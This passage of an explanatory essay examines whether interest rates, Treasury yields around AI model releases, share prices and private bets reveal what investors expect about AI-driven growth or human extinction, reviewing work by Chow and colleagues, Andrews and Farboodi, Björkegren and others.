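A second objection, made in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, is that even a trader who knew the truth couldn't profit from it. An investor who is sure that AI will kill everyone in 2035 could bet that interest rates will rise, but she gains only if other people become worried well before then, leaving her time to spend the money. Otherwise she has tied up her savings for nothing. Her best response is to spend more now, but one person's spending is too small to affect the world's supply of savings. The article estimates that tens of millions of people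 would have to save less before rates moved, so rates would reflect the beliefs of well-off savers rather than those of the best-informed investors. A reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the original post, similarly argued that no firm will pay an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

Chow and colleagues had two answers. They argued first that a bet on rising rates fails only if AI kills everyone before markets notice the danger, which requires both a very sudden takeover and very slow markets. If markets do notice, the profits could be large, since a rise of three percentage points would cut the value of a fund of long-term inflation-protected bonds by about 60%. They also argued that a pessimist can borrow and spend now, or give the money to AI safety research, without waiting for anyone to agree. If there is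 a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year and loans carry no interest, someone who borrows $10 will repay $5 on average.

The second answer makes sense for an individual who expects doom, but it doesn't support the argument about markets. Banks limit how much anyone can borrow, so the few people who are sure of doom can't borrow enough to move the price of US government debt. The first answer works well for an economic boom, which people would see coming and live to enjoy, but is much weaker for a sudden extinction. Low interest rates are therefore decent evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth, but they are poor evidence that investors had considered extinction and rejected it.

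### Other forces on interest rates

Real rates on thirty-year US debt rose by two percentage points during 2022. Chow and colleagues attributed this to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy, very probably correctly. But the rise was nearly three times what a 20% chance of extinction within thirty years would add. If ordinary events can move rates that much, nobody could pick out the effect of a moderate extinction risk. Chow and colleagues replied that the effect of 30% annual growth would outweigh all others, which is true but does not make extinction risk easier to detect.

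People who fear a catastrophe they might survive tend to save more, so that they have something to live on afterwards. Fear of an AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might therefore lower interest rates, while fear of one that killed everybody would raise them. Investors who feared both might leave rates about where they were.

Growth from AI may not raise interest rates. Decker (2025) observed in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* that progress makes products better as well as cheaper. If a dollar will buy something in 2045 that no amount of money can buy today, people have a reason to save more, which would push rates down. In the academic version of their argument, Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could have this effect, and that growth might not matter much to people who care mainly about being richer than their neighbors. In both cases the prospect of extinction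 would still raise rates.

Economic models of AI can imply either higher or lower interest rates. In Maresca (2025), households race to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, which could push rates up long before any breakthrough. A year later, Maresca published a model in which AI lowers rates.

### Bond yields when new models come out

Some of these difficulties matter less if one looks at how rates change when news about AI arrives, instead of at their level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this with the yields on US government bonds, the returns buyers get at current prices. The first version covered model releases in 2023 and 2024. A July 2026 update covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for the main models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

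Under Chow and colleagues' theory, yields should have risen if each new model made transformative AI seem closer. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drop was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus users expected general AI sooner, and yields hardly moved around the other 13. To test for chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared yield changes around the release dates with those around thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. The overall fall was larger than chance would easily explain within fifteen trading days on either side of a release, but the evidence was weaker over thirty days.

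Taken literally, their simplest model implies that an average release either cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the cuts in that chance add up to 2.9 points. Since a probability can't fall below zero, investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, which is nearly 60% over 30 years. It is very hard to believe that people lending to the US government at 1.6% above inflation thought the chance was that high.

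Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether the chance of extinction could be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative price. For long-term bonds, the relative price did change, so there must have been another cause, perhaps lower expectations of inflation.

Andrews and Farboodi consider several other explanations for the fall in yields. AI might shift wealth to rich people, who save more of it, or make ordinary savers fear for their wages. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that good news about AI makes government debt safer, because growth raises tax revenue much faster than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government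 debt. If so, yields could fall because investors are more hopeful about growth. Andrews and Farboodi found little matching change in the price of insurance against a US default, which is some evidence against this explanation.

The choice of models also matters. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added models that anyone can download and run, for a total of 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the release of closed models, rose by about the same amount around open ones, and barely moved on average across both. Some people consider open models more dangerous, so fear of extinction could explain the pattern. But Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. There are few releases to study, and although bond yields seem to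 react to AI news, nobody yet knows why, and the reaction can't be turned into a probability of doom.

### Today's rates and share prices

In mid-2026 PIMCO saw no consistent evidence that AI had raised interest rates. Economists disagree about whether it should. In a February 2026 poll reported in Robeco's *Divergent*, nearly 60% of the economists surveyed expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real rate, the rate that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. Thiagarajan, Mocuta and Im (2026), in *From AI productivity to disinflation*, report that policymakers are also divided, and that Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, argues AI could make room for lower rates.

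Under the formula, a rise of one percentage point in long-term real rates could have at least three explanations. Investors might think there is a 26% chance of extinction within thirty years, they might expect the economy to grow one point faster, or the government might have borrowed more than they expected. Only an increase of many points, with no other obvious cause, would be strong evidence that investors expected AI to transform or end the world.

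Share prices are a better guide to whether investors expect AI to make money, but they are almost no guide to whether investors expect extinction. A share in an AI company is valuable only in futures where its owner is alive and still has property rights. An investor who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI kills everyone can still pay a high price for Nvidia's shares because of the other 70%. Good news about growth also has an uncertain effect on share prices, since it raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's share price around model releases.

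Private bets on growth are easier to interpret. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) lists the economist Benjamin Moll among their opponents. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%, or somewhat more if one accounts for $240,000 meaning less to them after such a boom. The 20% applies only if humanity survives, because neither side can collect otherwise.

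*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes another of Caplan's bets. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if AI has dramatically changed the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Because Caplan is the judge, the bet can cover an economic collapse only if he survives it.
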